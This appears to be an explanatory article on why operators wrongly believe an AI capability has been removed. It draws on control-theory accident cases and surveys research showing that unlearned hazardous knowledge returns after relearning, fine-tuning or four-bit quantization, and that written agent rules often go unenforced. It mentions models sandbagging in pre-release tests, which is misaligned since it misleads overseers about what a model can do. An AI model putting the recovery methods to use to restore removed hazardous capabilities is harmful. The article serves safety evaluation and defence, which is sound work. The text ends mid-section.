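# Mistaken Beliefs That an AI Capability Has Been Removed or Switched Off, and How to Prevent Them

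## What removing or switching off a capability means, and how an operator can be wrong about it

People who run AI systems sometimes take away an ability, as when a developer trains a model to lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject or a company stops its office assistant from reading the web. A mistaken belief of removal is the belief that such a change has worked when the system can still do the thing. Suppose an administrator at a law firm turns off web access in the AI assistant's control panel, and the panel then shows web access as off. The switch disables only the search tool. The assistant can still open web pages through a tool for running short programs, which the firm's analysts use for spreadsheets. For three months, staff paste client documents into the assistant, wrongly believing that it can't reach the internet.

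The administrator in this story is the operator. An operator is anyone responsible for what an AI system may do, whether a developer, an evaluator who tests the system, an administrator, or a user who configures an agent (an AI system that carries out many steps by itself). A capability is something the whole system can do, whether it comes from the model's knowledge or from a tool, a permission or a connection.

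To read a web page, an assistant needs a model that can request the page, a tool that fetches it, permission to use the tool, and a network connection. Together these make one route to the capability. Removing any one of them closes that route, but the assistant loses the capability only when every route is closed. Finding one working route is enough to show that the capability is present, but an operator who wants to show that it is absent has to know all the routes, and operators often don't.

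### Where a capability can be taken away

A developer can intervene earliest by filtering documents on a subject out of the training data, so that the model is never trained on them. The model can still learn about the subject from documents the filter missed, and a capable model may work out some of the missing part from related knowledge. Information can also reach the model during use, when a user pastes in a document on the subject or a search tool fetches one. Filtering doesn't change models that have already been trained on the unfiltered text.

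To change an existing model, a developer has to modify its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Retraining a large model from scratch without the unwanted data is very expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute that uses further training to try to make the model lose particular knowledge or skills. If the training goes well, the model stops answering the questions in the forget set, the data or questions that represent what it should lose. The model may still hold some of that knowledge, and unlearning experiments have measured how much. Unlearning also leaves older copies of the weights unchanged, which is easy to forget when a company runs several versions at once.

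Refusal training also changes the weights, but its aim is to make the model decline certain requests. The model keeps most of its knowledge, and it needs some of that knowledge to recognise the dangerous questions it should decline.

Written instructions do not change the model's weights. The operator adds a sentence such as "Do not browse the web" to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before every conversation. The tool, the permission and the connection all remain in place, so if the model calls the tool anyway, the instruction alone will not stop the call.

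Tool permissions are set in the software around the model, which refuses the call when the model tries to use a forbidden tool. This makes the permission check an enforcement point, a part of the system that blocks or allows an action. The check blocks only the named tool, so other tools that can reach the same things remain available, as they did at the law firm. A weaker variant only leaves the tool out of the list given to the model, and whether a call would still go through then depends on how the vendor built the software.

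A product setting, the switch in the panel, tells the vendor's software to apply one or more of the other mechanisms, such as dropping a tool, refusing a call, or adding a sentence to the system prompt. Two switches with the same label can therefore do quite different things. Each also has a scope, the set of products, routes, users and data to which it applies. It changes nothing outside that scope, which might exclude the mobile app, the programming interface, or conversations that were already open when the administrator changed the setting.

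Finally, an engineer can block network traffic from the machine on which the system runs. Requests on the blocked path then fail whichever tool they come from, so the block works even if nobody has listed the tools. It doesn't remove the model's knowledge or its tools, and it leaves open any network path the engineer didn't know about. In 2026, for example, evaluators learned that test environments they had believed were sealed could reach the internet.

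An administrator can usually reach only some of these places. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists what the people in charge of an AI system can do once it is in operation. They can update the system prompt or the software around the model, bring in another model to manage one that misbehaves, add safeguards at the programming interface, or in extreme cases shut the system down. All of these except the shutdown leave the original model's knowledge in place.

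### Removal and suppression

Removal means that the system lacks the capability. Suppression means that the system still has the capability but usually doesn't show it. Trained refusals and written instructions are designed to suppress capabilities. Data filtering and unlearning aim at removal but may not achieve it.

Blocks outside the model are harder to classify. A firewall rule on the only route to the web removes web access from that system, but the model itself is unchanged and will have web access again as soon as someone installs it elsewhere with a connection. Whether the capability has been removed therefore depends on what counts as the system. "The model can't browse" leaves this unclear, and a colleague who hears it may move the model to another product, believing that it can't browse there either.

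The border is also blurred for knowledge, because with enough further training a model could probably learn almost anything it now lacks, including whatever somebody took out. Saying that a model lacks some knowledge therefore has to mean something like "restoring or teaching it would take more than a stated amount of effort". Without a stated amount, a claim of removal is hard to check.

Suppression can still be useful. A refusal that holds in 99 requests out of 100 may be enough for a homework helper. Problems arise when someone records the suppression as removal and plans as if the capability were gone.

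### Belief against fact

An operator can believe that a capability is on or off, and it can in fact be on or off.

| | In fact on | In fact off |
|---|---|---|
| **Believed on** | Correct. The operator has reason to keep the safeguards and to watch. | Wrong. Someone tries to use the capability, the attempt fails, and the operator hears about it. |
| **Believed off** | Wrong. Nobody tries to use the capability, so nothing fails. | Correct. The operator can do without safeguards against it. |

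The lower left cell, where a capability is believed to be off but is in fact on, is the mistaken belief of removal. It deserves separate treatment because ordinary use is unlikely to reveal the mistake. An employee who thinks the assistant can search the web will ask it to and notice within a minute if it can't, but one who thinks it can't search will never ask. The system will then look the same as if the switch had worked.

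Barrett and colleagues describe both errors as ways of losing control of an AI system. If the people in charge underestimate what the system can do, they build safety measures for a weaker one, and the real system then acts in ways those measures weren't meant to cover. They may underestimate it because new abilities have emerged, or because the model held back in tests before release ("sandbagging"). If they overestimate it, they rely on it for work it can't do, and the work fails. Barrett and colleagues developed these scenarios by reasoning through a diagram of a control system, using an invented intelligence agency as the example, so the scenarios show how such errors could lead to harm but not how often they do.

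An operator who believes a capability is on when it is off will usually notice the mistake. But if the capability is a safeguard, such as a filter that should catch leaked passwords, its absence can go unnoticed, just as a forgotten web connection can. In that case, the operator is also wrong about what the rest of the system can do, because they think it can't leak passwords when it can.

### The operator's picture of the system

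*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a piece of software, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from sensors. It chooses those commands using a process model, which is its internal picture of the process's current state. In a person, this model is what they believe is going on. The model can be wrong from the start, for instance because of poor training, or become wrong later because the feedback that should update it is incorrect, missing or late.

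In the law firm's control loop, the administrator is the controller, the assistant is the process, and the click is a command. The administrator's process model now lists web access as off. If the panel merely repeats the click, the administrator has received no feedback about the assistant to support that entry.

Leveson's main example is a chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, which Shell was restarting in 2014 after maintenance. The plant's designers and control-room staff believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactors, could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them. During the restart, the ethylbenzene and the catalyst reacted until a reactor exploded, although the protective devices worked as designed. The belief had been true when people formed it.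 A belief about an AI system can become outdated in the same way, because a vendor can add a tool or replace a model while the administrator's panel still shows the same status. Barrett and colleagues list such updates among the things a human controller may fail to take in.

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Leveson's theory say that accidents "often" occur when the process model is incorrect, but give no figure. They also sort unsafe commands into four types: failing to give a necessary command, giving an unsafe one, giving one too early or too late, and stopping one too soon or continuing it too long. Mistakenly believing that a capability has been removed mostly leads to the first type, because operators see no reason to block a capability they think is already off.

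### Mode error

Aviation researchers encountered a similar problem when computers took over much of the flying. A mode is a configuration that determines what a given input will do. Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that the many options flexible automation offers for each task place a burden on pilots, who must keep track of which mode the automation is in and what it is doing. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, classes this as a joint breakdown of human and machine, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

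Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission that included an aborted take-off. During the aborted take-off, 65 per cent of the pilots were unaware that the autothrottle was automatically controlling engine thrust, so they didn't disengage it. Only four of the twenty managed the automation completely correctly, and one of those four said he had just been following standard procedure. The scenario was designed to provoke such confusion, so the 65 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often it occurs on ordinary flights. But the result does show trained professionals in the lower left cell of the table, unaware that an automatic function was still working. Other pilots entered a new target for the flight path without activating a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't respond.

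Older machines changed mode only when someone operated a control. Newer flight systems also changed mode on their own, for example when the aircraft reached a set altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe configuration. This made a second kind of error possible, in which the pilot uses the controls correctly but fails to step in when needed. An AI product that its vendor updates overnight is more like these newer systems.

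### Commanded state and measured state

The commanded state is what the operator asked for, such as a setting that reads "off". The measured state is what a check of the running system found. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the two can differ. A commission appointed by the US President reported on the accident in October 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the report online.

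Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor and pressure in the cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam and water, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough that the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off, so the crew believed the valve was shut. According to the President's Commission, the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Cooling water escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The light had been installed after an incident a year earlier in which the valve had also stuck open.

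The crew had readings that suggested the valve was open. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe as a sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor remembered readings of around 230°F, and recorded temperatures reached 285°F. But the pipe had been running hot for some time because of a small leak, and he thought the rest of the heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building, but the crew did not connect that with the valve either. Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22. It is unclear who deserves the credit, and one of the control-room staff testified at one point that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

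The light that falsely showed the valve as closed was one of several causes of the accident. The crew also cut back the emergency cooling water because the water level was rising in another part of the system. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left that water running.

That morning, a member of the same crew also made the opposite mistake, believing that a function was on when it was off. He saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but missed two lights showing that valves on both pipes were closed. The crew discovered this after eight minutes, and the Commission found that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome. Two errors from one morning can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with the table.

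In the law firm's panel, "off" corresponds to the light, because it records the value the administrator set. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) calls displays "often a user's window to the world" and says they should depict it accurately, but this panel depicts only the administrator's click. To measure the actual state, somebody would have to let the running assistant try to fetch a page by each route and check whether it arrives. Even then, the result would be evidence only about the routes tested, on the day of the test.

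### What follows from the error

A false belief that a capability is off causes harm only through what people do, or fail to do, because of it. There are five failures to look for.

- Operators drop protections. They take down the barriers against something that they think can't happen, or never build them, as when the law firm lets staff paste in client documents without any further check.
- Nobody watches. An alarm or a log review for a capability that is supposedly gone looks like wasted effort, so no one sets it up.
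- People misread the evidence. When signs of the capability do appear, they explain them as something else, the way the supervisor at Three Mile Island explained the hot pipe.
- The false belief spreads. Colleagues, auditors and customers repeat it, and an operator may even write it into the system prompt, so that a model which has been told it has no internet access may take a real website for a simulated one.
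- Discovery comes late. With no one using the capability on purpose and no one watching for it, the first sign that anybody takes seriously may be the damage.

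## Unlearning: what stays in a model that no longer answers

Unlearning ideally produces a model that behaves as if it had been trained from scratch without the data it is meant to forget. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) calls this true forgetting and distinguishes it from two weaker results, in which the model stops expressing the knowledge or the traces of it inside the model become fainter. The survey covers work up to mid-2026, and none of the three families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. Yet many of these methods greatly lower test scores, and a low score is usually what persuades an operator that the knowledge is gone.

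### The objective and what it leaves out

The developer starts with two collections of text, the forget set and a retain set that represents everything the model should keep. At each step the training program takes some text from both, computes a single number called the loss, and changes the weights slightly to lower it. Afterwards the developer tests the model on the forgotten subject and on general questions, and adjusts the balance between the two collections until the model scores low on the forgotten subject but still high on general questions.

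In ordinary training, the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For each token (a word or a piece of one) it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Gradient ascent turns this round and trains the model to predict the forget set badly. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the version with a retain term, called gradient difference:

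Loss = −F + αR

Here F is the average prediction loss on the forget set, R is the same average on the retain set, and α is the weight the developer chooses for R. Because of the minus sign, the total falls as F rises. If α is zero, only gradient ascent is left, which tends to damage the model's other abilities too.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works further inside the model. As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random target and holds the others where they were. Its loss can be written as

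Loss = average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where x is a token in its context, h(x) is its activations at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(x) is the activations at the same layer in a frozen copy of the original. The random direction u has length one and stays fixed throughout, c sets how far along it to push, ‖·‖² is squared distance, and α again weights the retain term. When the subject comes up in a conversation, the later layers receive something close to noise, and the answers become guesses.

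Neither formula measures whether the information is still in the weights. In gradient difference, F rises whenever the model gives a low probability to any part of the forget text. Suppose the text reads "The full name of the author born in Kuwait City is", followed by a name. Most of those tokens are stock phrasing, so training can raise F a lot by making the phrasing improbable while barely changing the probability of the name. In RMU, scrambling the activations at one layer is enough to satisfy the first term, and nothing rewards changing the weights elsewhere that may hold the facts. The retain term in both formulas favours small changes, and blocking access to a fact usually takes a smaller change than removing it.

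Deeb and Roger define the missing quantity for facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning process. The process has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. Put less formally, someone who studied the unlearned weights by any method at all would learn nothing about which year is right. No one can calculate this for a large language model, so researchers have to estimate it from what the model does.

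### Two scores from one model

An experiment from October 2026 shows how far apart two such estimates can be. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tried to make a model unlearn hazardous material without harming its knowledge of legitimate science and security work that shares the same vocabulary. The method first runs harmless technical questions through the model and finds the directions V that account for 95 per cent of the variation in the resulting activations. It then applies gradient ascent to hazardous cybersecurity text, but passes every activation through the projection P = I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, before it reaches the newly trained weights. If a harmless question's activations lie within those directions, P maps them to zero, so the new weights have no effect on that question.

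Ronchetti tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 519 hazardous open-ended requests and 1,987 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a widely used benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The number of requests the model complied with fell from 93 (17.92 per cent) to 8 (1.54 per cent), a relative fall of 91.4 per cent. Its accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 49.32 to 48.01 per cent, or 26 fewer correct answers. Blind guessing would score 25 per cent.

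Together, the two results suggest that the capability was suppressed, since the model picks the right answer about as often as before but refuses much more readily. Ronchetti likewise writes that the change mainly steers the model towards refusing. An operator who saw only the first result would probably conclude that the capability was nearly gone, and might release the weights or remove a filter. One who saw only the second would conclude that the unlearning had failed and discard the model, although it now complies with far fewer hazardous requests.

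The other models in the experiment fit that account. SmolLM3-3B already complied with 98.8 per cent of the hazardous requests, and the method made no real difference, presumably because there was hardly any habit of refusing to build on. Granite-4.2-3B did lose hazardous knowledge, with its score on the cyber questions dropping from 38.4 to 28.1 per cent, but its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3. The 91.4 per cent reduction isn't very stable either. In the paper's main comparison, compliance on Qwen falls from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, a relative fall of about 83 per cent. When a harmless question and answer came before the hazardous request, the unlearned model's compliance was 15.80 per cent, still well below the original model's 37.38 per cent but ten times the headline compliance rate.

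Ronchetti also ran a relearning test and saw no recovery in 100 steps of further training. This is weak evidence of durable removal, because unlearning had lowered the model's score on the questions by only about one percentage point, which left almost nothing to recover. A method that removed nothing would also pass this test. Ronchetti lists the narrow margin among the limitations.

### How much comes back

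A relearning test that trains a model on the forgotten facts may simply teach them again. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another and split them at random. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them (628), and tested it on the remaining 157. A model that really lacked those 157 should stay near chance, since the other facts don't reveal them.

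They tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model, with the dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. All three lowered the scores, the last one less than the others, and retraining brought accuracy on the untouched facts back close to its original level. Their measure was

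Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

and it came out at 88 per cent or more for every method, among versions whose general accuracy had dropped by no more than 5 per cent.

The 88 per cent recovery rate isn't corrected for guessing, so reading it as "88 per cent of the knowledge survived" overstates the result. Suppose an original model scores 60 per cent on four-option questions. A model with no knowledge would score 25 per cent by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 42 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 53 per cent, which still keeps most of the original's margin over chance, about 80 per cent.

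Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep to 25 per cent, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the dates. So the need to protect other abilities isn't the only thing that limits these methods.

Deeb and Roger found one exception when they taught the model randomly generated birthdays by fine-tuning (further training on a small, specific data set) and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse. Some popular unlearning benchmarks also use invented facts added by fine-tuning, so a method can look more thorough on them than it would on knowledge from the original training.

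### What drives the return

Further training can bring back knowledge a model has unlearned, and whether the new data concerns the same subject appears to matter less than the earlier BLUR benchmark suggested. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's more relevant data sets were also larger, so the models trained on them had received more updates. When they equalised the number of updates, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. In one case, where the model had unlearned the Harry Potter books, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter.

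Yoon and colleagues then tested another explanation, the form of the sentences. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and had a model unlearn ten of them. They wanted to see whether further training would make it produce those authors' full names again. They trained one group of models on other questions about the same ten people and a second group on full-name questions about different people. They scored the similarity in wording between two sentences as 1 − d/m, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other and m is the length of the longer one. The same-form questions scored 0.45 against the target questions, and the same-topic questions scored 0.23.

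The same-form questions restored more than the same-topic data under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the same-topic data restored nothing, while the same-form data restored names within a few updates. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on stock phrases than on the names themselves, which suggests that the training had mostly suppressed a way of phrasing answers. Data with the same phrasing restored it, and the names returned too.

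Yoon and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to have another model reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. The two losses then rose together. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded set, the names did not reappear during the relearning test, and the model kept more of its other abilities. Deeb and Roger's caveat applies here, since the authors in TOFU are invented and the model had learned about them through fine-tuning. The finding is still a problem for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, because screening their data by topic may not catch harmless-looking data that brings back unlearned information.

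*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that unlearning disables a retrieval pathway shared by many facts, so reopening it for a few facts reopens it for the rest. That would explain how Deeb and Roger's test facts could return without appearing in the training data. The paper also finds that how accessible the forgotten knowledge is inside a model before relearning predicts how much of it returns afterward. The correlation is +0.33 after controlling for ordinary test scores, which is useful for comparing models but too weak to certify a single model.

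Ordinary scores can even be misleading about which unlearning method works best. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before relearning allowed the most knowledge to return after it, on three different models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models with nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten subject, and the ones trained with its added technique regained less knowledge. Two unlearned models with nearly the same test score can therefore hold quite different amounts of recoverable knowledge.

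### Recovery through ordinary maintenance

The experiments so far were designed to test whether knowledge would return. Companies also retrain models for reasons unrelated to the unlearned subject, and this can restore the knowledge too. In 2026 a researcher took six published versions of Llama 3 8B, each made to unlearn hazardous biology by a different method, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2 per cent on the biology questions. The version unlearned with RMU, one of the six methods, scored 28.1 per cent before the mathematics training and 69.5 per cent after it, while its general score fell from 62.5 to 59.2.

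The researcher counted an increase for five of the six methods, but the published figures show one for all six, the smallest being 5.2 points. The gradient-difference version rose from 26.4 to 54.1 per cent on biology, but its general score rose even more, from 24.9 to 54.7, because unlearning had broken the model and the mathematics training partly repaired it. Two others produced incoherent text whatever the question, so their higher scores are weak evidence that they retained the knowledge. The convincing evidence comes from RMU and a variant of it, which gained 41 and 24 points while their general scores fell.

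*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports the opposite for unlearning by representation misdirection. Fine-tuning on unrelated samples did not restore the knowledge, but a small number of related samples restored it fully, and biology samples even restored cybersecurity knowledge. The two sets of experiments differ in models and training data, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Operators therefore can't predict whether ordinary fine-tuning will undo unlearning. A team that tests a model and later fine-tunes it is relying on an out-of-date result, much as the staff at Moerdijk relied on tests of an older catalyst.

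Compression can have a similar effect without any new training data. Quantization, a form of compression, stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. At four bits, each weight must take one of 16 values on a scale set for its part of the model. Developers commonly run unlearning tests at full precision and compress the model afterwards.

In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) calculate how rounding a model's weights to four bits can erase the changes made by unlearning. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the narrowest gap between neighbouring four-bit values is about 0.00084. Gradient-based unlearning spreads its changes over all the weights and moves each one by about 0.000002. A weight therefore rounds to a different four-bit value only if it was already within that distance of a rounding boundary. If weights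 are spread evenly between the boundaries, about one in 400 changes value, and the rest round to the values they would have had without unlearning.

How much knowledge this brings back is less settled than the mechanism. Sadhu and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper that reported recovery of up to 83 per cent. In their own experiments, accuracy on hazardous biology rose much less, by up to 5 percentage points according to their abstract and 6 to 7 according to their introduction. They also found that methods which survived compression had often barely changed the model, with an average drop of 1.6 points on the forgotten subject. Mishra and Mehreen (2026) write in *QUAIL* that existing methods "almost entirely recover" the forgotten knowledge at four bits.

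According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), the finer steps of eight-bit storage can often preserve the changes that four-bit storage wipes out. The unlearning method matters too. *KUDA* (2026) tests a method whose forgetting mostly held at both four and eight bits, though the model became somewhat less useful in general at four. Sadhu and colleagues avoided the problem by concentrating the changes in a small part of the model and enlarging each one until it crossed a rounding boundary. Compression then lowered the hazardous score by a further 4 points. The most recent of these papers, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), traces the failure to solutions so finely balanced that small rounding errors undo them, and reports better results from steering the training towards more stable ones.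 The evidence for all of these fixes comes from the people who proposed them. Until others have tried them widely, a developer who ships a four-bit model needs to test the four-bit model itself.

### The case against relearning tests

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, doubt that recovered answers always show surviving knowledge. Their first concern is that the test itself may teach the model something. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on some of a set of multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, and its accuracy rose on the held-out questions too. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written, so it could not have been remembering these authors. The questions must share patterns that help with guessing, and in a relearning test on such data, the improvement would look like recovered knowledge.

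Prompts can carry information in the same way. One evaluation puts an automatically optimised string of 100 tokens in front of every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or roughly 1,500 bits. WMDP has about 1,300 biology questions with four options each, so storing the answers to 55 per cent of them takes around 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The string could in principle contain most of the answers. This is only an upper bound on its capacity, but Feng and colleagues also showed that an optimised string could raise an ordinary small model's score on these questions from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

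Feng and colleagues also worry about the answer format. A program can score a multiple-choice question by checking which letter, or which full answer, the model assigns the highest probability. For some unlearned models, relearning restored the letter score but not the full-answer score. With the optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9 per cent by letter and 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer out. The written-answer score matters more to an operator worried about what a model can explain to a user. Feng and colleagues argue that current tests may both overstate and understate how well unlearning works.

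The researcher who ran the mathematics experiment found something similar by reading what the models wrote, mainly in a second experiment that altered the same models' activations instead of training them. Among answers that had gone from wrong to right, the model's reasoning supported the answer in only 40 per cent of cases for RMU and 47 per cent for its variant. The rest contradicted themselves or gave the right letter without support. But on questions that these models had answered correctly all along, the reasoning supported the answer in only 63 and 60 per cent of cases. Much of the incoherence was therefore damage from unlearning, and not a sign that the regained answers were lucky. A smaller check after the mathematics training gave similar results, though the person judging knew which model had produced each answer.

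The objection undermines many of the reported percentages, but it doesn't explain the whole effect. Deeb and Roger ran their birthday test on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and the model scored at most 31.2 per cent, not far above chance. Mathematics problems can't teach a model biology, although they may restore its ability to handle exam questions. Even if only 40 per cent of the RMU version's 41-point gain were genuine, about 17 points would remain. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports recovery without adding new knowledge to the model. In most of the models it tested, five unlearning methods left more recoverable knowledge on questions that required combining several facts than on direct ones, so a test of only direct questions would have missed some of what remained.

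A generally broken model can also be mistaken for one that has unlearned a subject. The TRIAGE paper describes a version of the model Zephyr 7B that was trained to forget a subject. After relearning, its score on that subject rose by 16.5 points, while its general accuracy rose from 26.3 to 54.5 per cent. The relearning had repaired a general collapse, as with the gradient-difference model above. Without the general score, the low score before relearning would have looked like successful unlearning, and the later gain would have looked like recovered knowledge.

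### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

If unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge, filtering the subject out of the training data may be harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites O'Brien and colleagues, who found that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data was ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than models with the best safeguards added after training.

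The newest results are less encouraging about filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about one billion parameters, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. They used a classifier to rank the training documents by medical content and removed the top fifth of the data. They then measured how much medical text each finished model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They compared four treatments: filtering documents, filtering single tokens, filtering documents and then applying RMU, and their own method, which filters documents and also runs gradient ascent on some of the removed ones at regular intervals throughout training.

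| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Documents filtered, with gradient ascent during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

*Millions of tokens of medical text needed to catch up with an unfiltered model, as measured by Glarou and Jaggi.*

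At the largest size, the model with filtered documents caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Adding RMU raised that number by half, and the combined method raised it about twentyfold. The combined method's advantage grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model. The table doesn't show whether filtering beats RMU, because they applied RMU to a model whose data they had already filtered. Catching up here means predicting medical articles equally well, which is easier than giving sound medical answers. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

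Modern training sets are so large that it is hard to label them well enough for filtering, so *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) favours another approach. During training, the developer steers the unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights, then deletes those weights before release. The paper cites experiments in which this still worked when the labels had caught only half of the harmful samples, whereas filtering fails in that situation. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this approach also lets a developer keep two versions of a model, one with the capability for trusted users and one without. That paper concerns models trained on biological sequences, and notes that earlier work had left open how well filtering in such models withstands later training, and whether larger models resist it better or worse.

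## Settings and written rules that do not reach everything the system can do

Only people who train a model or hold its weights can filter its data or make it unlearn something. Everyone else who wants to remove a capability relies on switches in a vendor's control panel and rules written in plain language. Both work only if something in the system acts on them when a forbidden action is about to happen.

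### From the click to the enforcement point

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, illustrates the steps between changing a setting and the change taking effect. An organisation can put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on its emails and documents. An administrator can then create a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from using anything with a chosen label in its answers.

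When the administrator saves the policy, Microsoft's systems store it for the apps that have to apply it, but it blocks nothing until an app checks it. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise a document, the app has to find out whether the organisation has an active policy, read the document's label, and withhold the content if the two match. That check is the enforcement point, and every app that offers Copilot needs one. When Microsoft introduced the policy in March 2025, it covered only Copilot Chat. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025), Microsoft had to add the checking code to the Office apps before the policy could work there too.

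A check that works as designed can still let through more than an administrator expects. Microsoft says a labelled document may appear among the sources listed under an answer even though Copilot doesn't use its content. Changes can also be slow to take effect. In mid-2025 Microsoft warned administrators that Copilot's agents could take up to 24 hours to disappear for users after someone disabled them.

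A saved setting or a written rule can fail in four ways:

- Nothing enforces it.
- It covers only some of the routes to the capability.
- A fault skips it.
- Its scope changes later.

### Rules that nothing enforces

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Developers give it standing instructions, including security rules, in a text file called CLAUDE.md. Claude Code also has built-in controls that don't depend on how the model interprets those instructions. For example, a deny rule blocks a matching command before the agent can run it. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many of the security rules in these files a built-in control could enforce.

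A developer might write "never run npm publish" in an agent's instruction file, to stop it from using the command that releases a software package to the public. A deny rule can enforce that. The next line might forbid the agent to put customer secrets in logs. No built-in control can enforce this, because something has to judge what counts as a secret, so the rule depends on the model. Nothing in the file marks the difference, and even the npm rule is only a request until the developer creates the deny rule in the settings.

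Yan searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, on 14 August 2026, and kept the files from 481 of the 647 projects examined. A program split the files into lines and sentences and picked out 4,661 that contained words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judged for each one whether breaking the rule could harm security or privacy and, if so, whether Claude Code has a built-in control that can apply the same rule without extra code. A control counted as a match only if it fit the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition, and who had to approve, and did not also block many harmless actions.

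The model counted 870 security rules and found a matching control for 144 of them, or 16.6 per cent. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 lines without seeing the model's answers or each other's. Both considered 115 of these lines to be security rules, and they agreed about the matching control on 111. After they had settled their disagreements under a strict standard, only 35 per cent of the model's matches survived. The model had also missed about a third of the real security rules. Yan weighted the sample to correct for both errors, and the published error rates lead to the same result:

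Matches that survive ≈ 144 × 0.35 ≈ 50

Security rules among the 4,661 lines ≈ 870 × 0.894 ÷ 0.672 ≈ 1,157

Share with a matching control ≈ 50 ÷ 1,157 ≈ 4.4 per cent

The practitioners accepted 89.4% of the model's 870 security rules, and the model found 67.2% of all real security rules.

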